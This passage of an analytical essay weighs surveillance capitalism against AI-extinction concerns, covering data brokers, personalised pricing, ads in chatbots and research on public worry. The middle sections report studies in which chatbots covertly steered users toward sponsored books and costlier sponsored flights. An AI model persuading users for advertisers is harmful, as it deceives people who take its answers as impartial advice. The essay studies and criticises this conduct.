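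Market power explains less, because GM has many competitors. Drivers couldn't choose a more private car based on facts that GM hadn't clearly disclosed. Enforcement was slow and fairly mild. The FTC's order, finalised in January 2026, bars GM from sharing location or driving data with consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get drivers' consent before collecting such data, with exceptions such as emergencies. The order included no fine for what GM had already done.

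### From the phone to the government

Phone location data usually passes through more companies. An app that needs a user's location, such as a weather app, may share it with a data broker through the broker's software. A broker can also collect locations by taking part in automated auctions for ad space. In December 2024, the FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of doing this and of keeping the data even when it lost the auction.

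Location records usually identify a phone by a code rather than its owner's name, but this offers little protection. The addresses where a phone is kept at night and on weekdays are often enough to identify its owner, because few people share both a home and a workplace. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter used commercially available location data linked to the dating app Grindr to identify a senior American priest, who resigned.

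Another broker, Gravy Analytics, claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. The FTC acted against it in the same month as it did against Mobilewalla. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold data to US government agencies, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that immigration authorities had used such data to find people to arrest. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies considered a warrant unnecessary for data anybody could buy. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules in buying and using this data.

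A billion devices were exposed, but very few people by comparison are known to have lost a job or their freedom because of broker data, partly because a person under arrest may never learn how officers found them. Most of this harm would disappear without individual records, as it would for GM's drivers. Zuboff's theory explains why companies collect and sell such data, but it explains less about government purchases, which depend on a gap in the law that legislators could close by requiring a warrant.

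Market power is a poor explanation here too, because hundreds of brokers compete. With so many brokers, it is impractical for a person to ask each one to delete a file, so in January 2026 California opened a website where residents can send one deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August. The system doesn't cover data that companies collected directly from their own customers, so a weather app can keep its record of a Californian's movements even after brokers delete their copies.

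### Random prices and personal prices

An online shop can show two customers different prices for the same box of cereal for at least two reasons. It may be running a test that randomly shows some people $4 and others $5, to learn how many still buy at the higher price. Or it may have used a profile of one customer to judge that they would pay more. The customers can't tell which has happened, but only the second is surveillance pricing, in which a company uses data about a person to set that person's price.

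In January 2025 the FTC published early findings from documents supplied by six companies that help shops set prices, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The companies' tools could draw on a customer's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts. The companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing chains. Because the documents were confidential, the FTC's staff gave hypothetical examples, such as a shop that identifies new parents and shows them the more expensive baby thermometers first. The study is good evidence of what the tools can do, but it doesn't estimate how many shoppers have paid more because of them.

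The best-known price test came that December. Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a campaign group, had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries on Instacart, a delivery service, at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. The organisers estimated that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would pay that much extra only if it kept getting the higher prices, which is unlikely if prices are assigned at random each time.

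Instacart said the tests were random and used no personal data, and the volunteers' results did not contradict this. It stopped the tests later that month. By the no-profile test, the price tests could have run just as well on a site with no information about its customers. Random tests can still lead to personal pricing, though, because a shop that records which kinds of customers kept buying at $5 can charge customers like them $5 next time.

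Personal pricing helps some shoppers and hurts others. Suppose a shop buys an item for $5, and one customer would pay up to $12 for it while another would pay up to $8. If the shop must charge both the same price, it does best at $12, where it makes $7 from one sale, compared with $6 from two sales at $8. The second customer goes without. With personal prices, he can buy the item for $8, and the first customer still pays $12. But if the first customer would pay only $10, the shop's best single price is $8, and personal pricing makes her pay $2 more.

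In either case, the shop can charge her more only if she won't buy the item somewhere else. Market power is therefore the best explanation of this harm, and the profile makes it worse by helping the shop recognise customers who have few alternatives or don't compare prices. Zuboff's theory explains why the shop has the profile, but even predicting exactly what she would pay would gain the shop little if a rival next door sold the same item for $8.

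Since November 2025, New York has required many personalized prices to carry the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A random test like the one Instacart described wouldn't need the notice, since it uses no personal data. Sellers don't have to disclose whether the price is higher or lower than what other people pay, so shoppers still have to check another shop to find out whether they are getting a bad deal. In 2025, legislators in California and Colorado proposed banning personalized pricing, but neither bill passed that year.

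## Do AI chatbots extend the same business model?

Zuboff says that AI is a continuation of surveillance capitalism. For a chatbot, this would mean that the company collects more data from conversations than it needs to answer them, uses the extra data to predict what people will do, and sells the predictions. Where that is true, people who worry about data extraction and people who worry about superintelligence are arguing about the same companies and often the same product. Several of the largest companies have connected their chatbots to advertising since late 2025, so researchers can now compare the claim with what those companies do.

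### How advertising entered chatbots

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using what people say to its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (Meta, 2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. Meta promised not to base ads on conversations about sensitive topics such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, but made no such promise about posts. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user, so a friend's conversation can give Meta information about someone who never opens the chatbot.

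OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", as Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, but in January 2026 the company announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them from influencing answers, never sell users' data to advertisers, and not try to maximise time spent in the app. The ads began on 9 February for American adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. OpenAI does not show them near topics such as health and politics, or to users it believes are under 18. People on the free tier can opt out of ads by accepting fewer messages a day.

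OpenAI soon expanded the data it used to target ads. The January announcement described contextual advertising, based on the current conversation. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the version launched 24 days later also used past chats and past responses to ads, which makes it behavioural advertising. Users can turn this personalisation off. By the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) was describing a tracking pixel and "custom audiences", a term that usually means groups an advertiser defines from its own customer lists.

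The business has grown quickly too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which now covers 89 countries. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the company's finance chief said in early December that ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. The higher figure follows a Cyber Monday spike and may not last.

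Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and is preparing them for its Gemini chatbot. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes an advertisement for an engineering director who would match ads to clues from several messages. Google later made the job title less explicit but didn't change the description. Microsoft already shows ads in its Copilot chatbot. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes software that looks for moments in a Copilot conversation when an ad is unlikely to annoy the user, then picks one. In a 20-day test, the software raised revenue per thousand by 22% and ad coverage by 74%.

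Anthropic is the main exception. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out ads inside or beside the answers of its chatbot, Claude, and says the company makes its money from business contracts and subscriptions. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains if people distrust chatbots with ads. It has also left open the possibility of changing this policy, promising only to explain why if it does.

### What a conversation reveals that a click does not

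People can reveal more about themselves to a chatbot than through clicks or searches. A man who clicks on an article about mortgages reveals little, since he could be a homeowner, a student or someone passing the time. If he searches for "mortgage after missed payments", the search company can see what he wants and guess why. He might tell a chatbot that he is getting divorced, wants to keep the house until his daughter finishes school, and can afford £900 a month. An ad network would have to infer those facts from hundreds of clicks and would get some of them wrong.

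In his next few messages, he dismisses the idea of selling, asks twice whether the lender will contact his employer, and sounds relieved when the chatbot mentions a payment break. A company that stored the exchange would know both what he needs and which arguments work on him. OpenAI makes a milder version of this point when it tells advertisers that users explain their goals, priorities and constraints.

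*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots can also connect conversations through "memories" inferred from earlier chats. It adds that many people sign in, which ties the record to a name and email address, whereas much web tracking follows only a browser.

This blurs the line between contextual and behavioural advertising. A newspaper can place a wine ad beside an article about wine without knowing anything about the reader. A chatbot can also choose an ad from the divorced man's current conversation without a stored profile, but the conversation already contains much of what a profile would. A law that banned profiles but allowed contextual ads would therefore protect him much less in a chatbot than on a newspaper's website.

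Jazlan and colleagues also typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded where the data went. Seventeen sent data to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's web address or identifier, which doesn't reveal the text but lets the recipient recognise the same chat again. Three smaller services sent readable parts of the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. Private modes, where they existed, reduced the tracking substantially.

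Claude has no ads, yet it passed a keyword from the prompt to a customer-support company, so a chatbot can expose conversations even if its maker doesn't sell ads. Gemini and Meta AI sent nothing to outsiders, but Google and Meta run two of the largest advertising businesses in the world and don't need to send the data elsewhere.

### An ad beside the answer and an ad inside it

ChatGPT places its ads below its replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how it chooses them:

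1. Software converts the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for ads that match.
2. A language model reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other programs check each candidate's relevance and likely engagement, and remove ads that break the rules or have used up their budget.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

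The model that answers the user is not involved in this, but the process still fits Zuboff's account of Google quite well, because OpenAI keeps the conversation and sells advertisers a chance to influence the user. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase, so accurately predicting what the user will do is worth money to both them and OpenAI.

An ad inside a chatbot's answer would work differently from one below it. Anthropic gives the example of someone who has trouble sleeping. A chatbot without advertisers would ask about stress, surroundings and habits, while one working for advertisers would also look for a chance to make a sale and might blame the mattress. The user can ignore a mattress ad below the answer, but if the answer itself recommends a new mattress, she can't tell whether that is advice or advertising.

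Ads kept separate from answers could still affect them indirectly. Longer conversations leave more room for ads, and Anthropic argues that this rewards a company for keeping people talking when the most useful answer may be a short one. Roytburg (2025) quotes an expert who expected Meta's next step to be bots designed to keep people talking. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent, but *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't inspect the training that shapes its answers. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by switching ads off for a random group of free users and letting outsiders compare the answers the two groups get over a year.

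### Whether people notice a sponsored answer

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five leading AI models, which promoted the sponsored books in different ways.

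| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

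The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Listing the sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between search and neutral chat could easily be due to chance. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, about one participant in three switched to them, and only 22% reported any bias. The labels barely helped, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could also be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to spot but reduced the chatbot's success by about a third.

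One person in three is far more than the one in 10,000 whose behaviour changes because of the extra data behind a targeted ad. But the participants had come to pick a book and didn't have to pay for it, so a nudge towards one thriller over another met little resistance. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book, those who had faced persuasion were no more likely to keep the book than those who had used search, so the chatbots changed which book people chose without making them value it more. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

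The result supports Zuboff's fear that companies can steer people without their noticing, but only partly supports her explanation of how. The chatbot steered participants in one short shopping session, without months of stored data about them. Its influence came mainly from controlling the advice, which is closer to Doctorow's account of Google putting a wrong fact at the top of its results.

A model can promote a sponsor's product even when it costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits a study in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement from the company running the chatbot, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It also tests defences, the best of which was a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words). This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero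 in two OpenAI models. The defence is encouragingly easy to use for anyone who knows about it, but most of Salvi's participants didn't suspect that they needed one.

### Hitzig, Radsch and the fear that limits will erode

These experiments make OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of its answers very important, but Zoë Hitzig doubts the promise will last. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she left the day the ads began and explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

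Hitzig accepts that AI is expensive to run and doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself. But people told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, creating what she calls "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her concern that using this archive for advertising could lead to manipulation. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* reports that she compares OpenAI's assurances with Facebook's early promises to give users control over their data.

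Her point about consent is strongest for conversations from before 2026. Someone who described a miscarriage to ChatGPT in 2024 had no reason to think that OpenAI would one day sell advertising. OpenAI's ban on ads near health topics gives that person some protection, but only as long as OpenAI keeps it.

The record so far gives Hitzig's prediction some support. Within weeks, OpenAI widened the data it uses for ads, and in August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. But it still says that advertisers don't influence its answers. Hitzig also complains that, since the ads arrived, OpenAI may have lost interest in the bigger problems AI poses for society. That reverses the displacement claim, because the advertising business would be drawing a laboratory's attention away from safety.

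Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants governments to act before this business model spreads. In a July 2026 article for Project Syndicate, *AI Will Supercharge Surveillance Capitalism*, she argues that AI companies could copy and intensify a business model that exploits personal data and rewards psychological manipulation. She begins with Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide in 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. Garcia learned through her lawsuit that the company had designed its characters to pass as romantic partners and therapists. When her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot neither gave a warning nor referred him to anyone.

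The case is a strong argument for regulating chatbots but weaker evidence that surveillance capitalism is the cause. A company that charged a monthly fee instead of selling ads would also profit from a character its users couldn't bear to leave. Radsch's January essay, *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, offers a broader explanation that fits better. It blames concentrated markets and weak regulation as well as business models based on surveillance.

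### What the theory leaves out

Much of the money in AI comes from customers who pay for it directly. OpenAI lists advertising, subscriptions, business products and fees from developers as sources of income. Its ads bring in $3 billion a year, or about $2.50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with the roughly $55 that Meta earns from each daily user. Anthropic, which has no ads, had revenue of $16.3 billion and a loss of $80.7 billion, according to press reports of a draft stock-market filing that EconoTimes lists.

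Unlike Facebook users, chatbot subscribers are paying customers who can reduce the company's revenue by cancelling. A law firm that pays for a chatbot to check contracts also has lawyers who can negotiate how its data is used. Zuboff's comparison of users to raw material fits these customers poorly, but it fits the hundreds of millions of people on free tiers much better. A company under pressure to reduce its losses has an obvious reason to earn more from those free users.

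It isn't yet clear how well the ads work. OpenAI mentions a shop that made three times its ad spending in sales, but that figure doesn't show how many of the customers would have bought anyway. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining that they saw no results days before OpenAI celebrated its first $1 billion rate.

Another objection is that much of a language model's training material isn't behavioural surplus. It is public text such as encyclopedias, news articles and books. The writers may have a good complaint about copyright or pay, but companies didn't obtain their work by watching them. By Zuboff's standard, using conversations to improve a chatbot's answers doesn't count as surplus either, because it resembles Google's early use of searches to improve its search engine. A conversation about a man's mortgage becomes surplus when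 the company uses it to sell him something.

Other AI models do learn from behavioural surplus. Meta's GEM, a large model that helps choose ads, learns from how people respond to the ads they see. Meta (2025) says that users interact with ads on its platforms billions of times a day, though few of these interactions are clicks or purchases. Zuboff's claim is clearly right about GEM, increasingly right about free chatbots, and mostly wrong about a model that a bank rents to write software.

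Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks her theory is already out of date. In *Can we escape AI slavery?* (Varoufakis, 2026), he treats a ChatGPT subscription as an ordinary product, like car insurance, and expects that business to fail because costs are rising much faster than income. He fears an assistant that remembers years of a person's wishes and disappointments, keeps them company, and can tell how far to push them, so that leaving it for a competitor would feel like a divorce. Its owner could then collect what he calls "cloud rents", income from controlling access to people instead of from making things to sell. He calls this "light years beyond mere surveillance capitalism", which he describes as machines spying on people for advertisers.

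That is a narrow version of Zuboff's theory, which also covers steering people and so could already include much of what he describes. Users' dependence on chatbots is the newer part. A recommender can hold people's attention, but few would grieve for it, whereas the Character.AI case suggests that some users become that attached to chatbots. But his evidence for the wider economic change is poor. His main example is Instacart, which he says sets prices from each shopper's past behaviour. Instacart's known price tests were apparently random, and the company had stopped them two months before he wrote.

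### How advertising pays for AI

Meta's advertising profits could cover losses on its chatbot for years. According to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), the company's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly to expand its computing power for AI. That was 55 cents for every dollar of advertising revenue, up from 39 cents a year earlier. A week before it published those results, Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model meant to compete with the best in the world.

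Advertising no longer covers all of Meta's spending. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, and that its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to minus $2.1 billion in the quarter. Meta is moving money out of virtual reality and creating a new class of non-voting shares, partly to pay for future investment. Investors would probably be less willing to buy those shares if Meta had no advertising business.

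Not all of this spending is a bet on superintelligence, because the same kind of computing power also ranks posts and chooses ads. Revenue from better ads pays for more computers, which can train better ad models and chatbots, and the chatbot's conversations now help choose ads. Google is in a similar position, with a huge advertising business and a leading AI laboratory that is now hiring someone to build ads.

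Limits on behavioural advertising could therefore slow the development of advanced AI at some companies. If a law had cut Meta's advertising revenue by a fifth in 2025, the company would have lost about $39 billion, more than a quarter of what it plans to invest in 2026. Meta could replace that money by borrowing or selling more shares, and companies that rely on subscriptions would be barely affected. But people who want to slow the race to superintelligence have a practical reason to support a privacy law, even if they don't object to targeted ads.

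## Does superintelligence talk reduce public concern or news coverage?

Critics of AI safety say that attention is limited, and its defenders reply that people can worry about two things at once. Both are right, but neither point shows how much attention extinction warnings have taken from other harms. Researchers have some evidence on what the public worries about and what the news covers, but most of it concerns bias, misinformation and jobs, not the collection of personal data.

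### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

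The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in subject. One group read five items about existential risk, another read five about harms AI was already causing, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits.

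In the first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. They came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, because someone might be sure that AI will put some people out of work but doubt that this will matter much. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked another 4,800 Americans all three questions.

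The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. To test for displacement, we also need to know how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
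| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant would their impact be? | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
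| How significant would their impact be? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests, which matters here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, we would expect three or four of those tests to be statistically significant even if none of the effects were real.

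If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about what AI does today. Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only the rise in Study 1 has a p-value below the cutoff.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is awkward because it is what critics would predict if present harms look trivial beside the end of humanity. The adjusted P of 0.051 just misses the 0.05 cutoff, but that is a poor reason to ignore the result, since 0.049 would have been almost identical evidence.

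A better reason to doubt the fall in Study 2 is that Study 3 asked the same question and found a small rise. Study 3 had more participants, and each rated every harm on the list, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. Study 3's unadjusted P value of 0.45 suggests that its result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, half the fall in Study 2. Averaging the two results, weighted by sample size, gives a fall of only 0.09 points on a ten-point scale. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so British readers may react differently. Repeating the experiment in Britain would settle whether they do.

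The impact question may also not accurately measure how serious people think each risk is. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, even though existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps most people give any serious problem an eight or a nine, which leaves little room to rate extinction higher. If so, the question is not very sensitive to changes in either direction.

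### What the experiments could miss

Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would forget the headlines within days, or whether hearing about extinction every day for a month would make them tired of the whole subject of AI. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the sample for ideology and gender, but Prolific users may be unusually comfortable with technology.

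The control group read nothing, so the experiment shows only what happens when people read about extinction in addition to what they already know. In a newspaper, the extinction story may replace another one. If an editor drops an article on data brokers to make room, readers lose what they would have learned from that article, even if the extinction story doesn't change their existing worries.

The experiments are more reassuring about familiar harms than about obscure ones. Nearly everyone has heard that AI might take jobs, and a few headlines about superintelligence are unlikely to make them forget it. Far fewer people know that a weather app can pass their location to a broker, and they can't worry about that until somebody tells them.

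Hoes and Gilardi report that their participants saw ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the most pressing immediate risks. They report no separate result for privacy or tracking. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which is more modest than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

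### Search data from 2023

Hoes and Gilardi controlled what people read, while Grunewald looked at what people did in 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was suddenly in the news. Swoboda and colleagues cited his analysis in their reply to the critics. Grunewald works on AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

Grunewald used Google data to compare searches before, during and after that spring, when the open letter came out, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the statement on extinction was published. Searches for prominent critics, such as Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, stayed about the same or rose during and after the burst of coverage. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose.

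But searches for all these subjects might have gone up simply because ChatGPT had made everyone curious about AI. Grunewald therefore built a causal model, in which general interest in AI affects both searches about extinction and searches about other subjects. He adjusted for that general interest and attributed whatever link remained to the talk of extinction. For most of the 14 topics he tested, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The clearest exceptions went in both directions:

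- A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation.
- The same rise went with a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics".

The model works only if nothing else affects both kinds of search, and many things could. If senators question an AI executive about extinction and bias on the same afternoon, searches for both will jump, and the model will show one causing the other. Grunewald admits that such factors probably exist and calls this weak evidence.

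Copyright searches grew more than those for any other topic Grunewald tested, by 1.3 standard deviations. If the model is right, talk of extinction reduced attention to copyright while that attention was growing fast, so the growth would have hidden the reduction. However, Grunewald points out that copyright is a broad subject and that many people who search for it have no interest in AI.

None of his 14 topics was privacy, tracking or targeted advertising. The closest was Meredith Whittaker, who often speaks about surveillance, and he found no clear effect on searches for her.

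Grunewald also found that Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the extinction coverage. One likely reason is that reporters wanted someone to disagree with Hinton, and these critics did it well. The warnings gave them a larger audience, but new followers who enjoyed the argument did not necessarily read about data collection.

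Outside search and social media, he noted that two large foundations were still making grants to groups working on current harms.

### A finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry" is a hypothesis, used in research on attitudes to climate change, that people can sustain only so much concern, so a new fear reduces their concern about older ones. If it applies to AI, people who become afraid of extinction will care less about their privacy.

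Opinion polls show that many people hold both worries. In a YouGov survey from before the surge of September 2026, 83% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy and 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% had both concerns. The overlap was probably larger, since anxious people tend to worry about many things. But the survey can't show whether people with both concerns would have worried more about privacy if they had never thought about extinction.

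Grunewald also discusses a longer-running comparison, environmental politics. Burning fuel causes both climate change and air pollution, and air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Santosh Harish, whom Grunewald cites on air pollution, doesn't think decades of talk about climate change made governments neglect air pollution. We would expect such neglect if talk about a distant catastrophe drew attention away from nearer harms. Harish says that rich countries took up climate change after they had got air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

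Grunewald accepts that this doesn't settle the matter, because the air might have become even cleaner if nobody had talked about climate change. The order of events is also different for AI. By Harish's account, rich countries had dealt with much of their air pollution before climate change became an issue. The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law when politicians began to hear about superintelligence, so a competing issue could do more harm to privacy.

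### Extinction's share of the news

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos measured how often news outlets in 27 countries wrote about different AI risks. They searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms, and kept only those from national outlets with a published rating of their political leaning. They could download only about a quarter of the remaining articles, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. They then used the AI model GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect and sort the effects into categories.

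Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of these articles, or about 1,180. Privacy appeared in 13.6%, or about 2,200. Economic risks such as job losses appeared in about 25%, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, and discrimination in 13%. An article could count in several categories.

As a rough estimate from these numbers, privacy would have appeared in about 160 more articles over almost three years, an increase of 7%, if nobody had written the extinction articles and editors had filled the space with other stories about AI's harms in the usual proportions. The loss to privacy coverage would be smaller if editors had used the space for elections or sport, and larger if the reporters who covered extinction were the ones most likely to cover privacy.

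Extinction's 7% share of AI coverage is also an average over three years. The share was probably much higher in May and June 2023 and much lower in early 2022. Sorting Allaham and colleagues' articles by month could show whether privacy stories became rarer when extinction stories were most common.

Their figure for privacy is less reliable than the one for extinction. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the effects by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them into an irrelevant category. They scored its accuracy on broad categories, and privacy is only part of one, legal and rights-related risks. The sample also left out any privacy story that didn't mention AI. For example, it might have missed a report on General Motors selling drivers' data, which is the kind of harm Zuboff is concerned about.

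### Share and volume

A subject can get a smaller share of the news and still get more coverage. Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 10% of them are about privacy. The next year it publishes 2,000, and 6% are about privacy. Privacy's share has fallen, but the number of articles about it has risen from 100 to 120.

Several studies that Allaham and colleagues cite found that AI coverage has grown sharply, so a topic's share of that coverage can fall even as the number of articles about it rises. A critic can therefore cite the share as evidence of displacement, while a defender can use the number of articles to argue the opposite.

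Which figure is more useful depends on what the coverage is for. A regulator who needs a reporter to expose a data broker is better off with 120 articles than with 100. A person who reads ten articles about AI a week would have seen one about privacy each week in the first year, but only three every five weeks in the second.

Neither figure measures displacement by itself, because nobody knows how many privacy articles the outlet would have run without the talk of extinction.

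### Which warnings persuade people

News coverage of AI causing human extinction would crowd out other worries less if readers found it unconvincing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition.

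In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 people each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs came first, and children also scored highly. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

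Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in search data. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. For most of this period, a vivid present harm attracted more public interest than the risk of extinction did.

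Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people who fear extinction should campaign on jobs and children. If others follow this advice, people worried about superintelligence will pay to publicize present harms, which is the opposite of what critics predict. But privacy wasn't one of the six themes. A successful campaign about children's friendships with chatbots could push location tracking further down the public's list of worries, even if the campaign never mentioned extinction.

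The test is limited evidence about displacement. It made people choose between messages, so one theme could gain support only if another lost it. The results show which message people chose, but not whether hearing about extinction makes someone care less about jobs. The test also took place eleven months before a warning about extinction reached more people than any earlier one had.

### The lull of early 2026

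Talk about extinction has risen and fallen since 2023, which allows a rough natural test. If this talk displaces concern about personal data, that concern should have recovered when the talk died down and dropped when the talk returned.

Talk of an AI apocalypse seemed to have faded by March 2026. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an introduction to the views of the AI researcher Nate Soares, recalled the warnings of a few years earlier and added, "And then: we moved on." This is an impression, since the introduction doesn't measure coverage or concern. The neighbouring items in the same series were a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, who writes about smartphones and childhood, and a discussion of trading privacy for safety, so at least one small outlet covered all three subjects.

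Talk about human extinction from AI declined more than fear of it did, so news coverage is a poor guide to how worried people are. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

Concern about privacy was high during the lull. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of American voters said in April that AI hurts privacy and 13% said that it helps. For jobs, the split was 56% to 21%. However, showing that concern had recovered would require results for the same question from 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height.

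Gallup's longer record covers AI in general. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, before the September surge. General unease and talk of extinction both fell after 2023, but unease rose again first. Something other than extinction warnings must have revived it. Concern about jobs is an obvious candidate, since 79% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs.

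### September 2026

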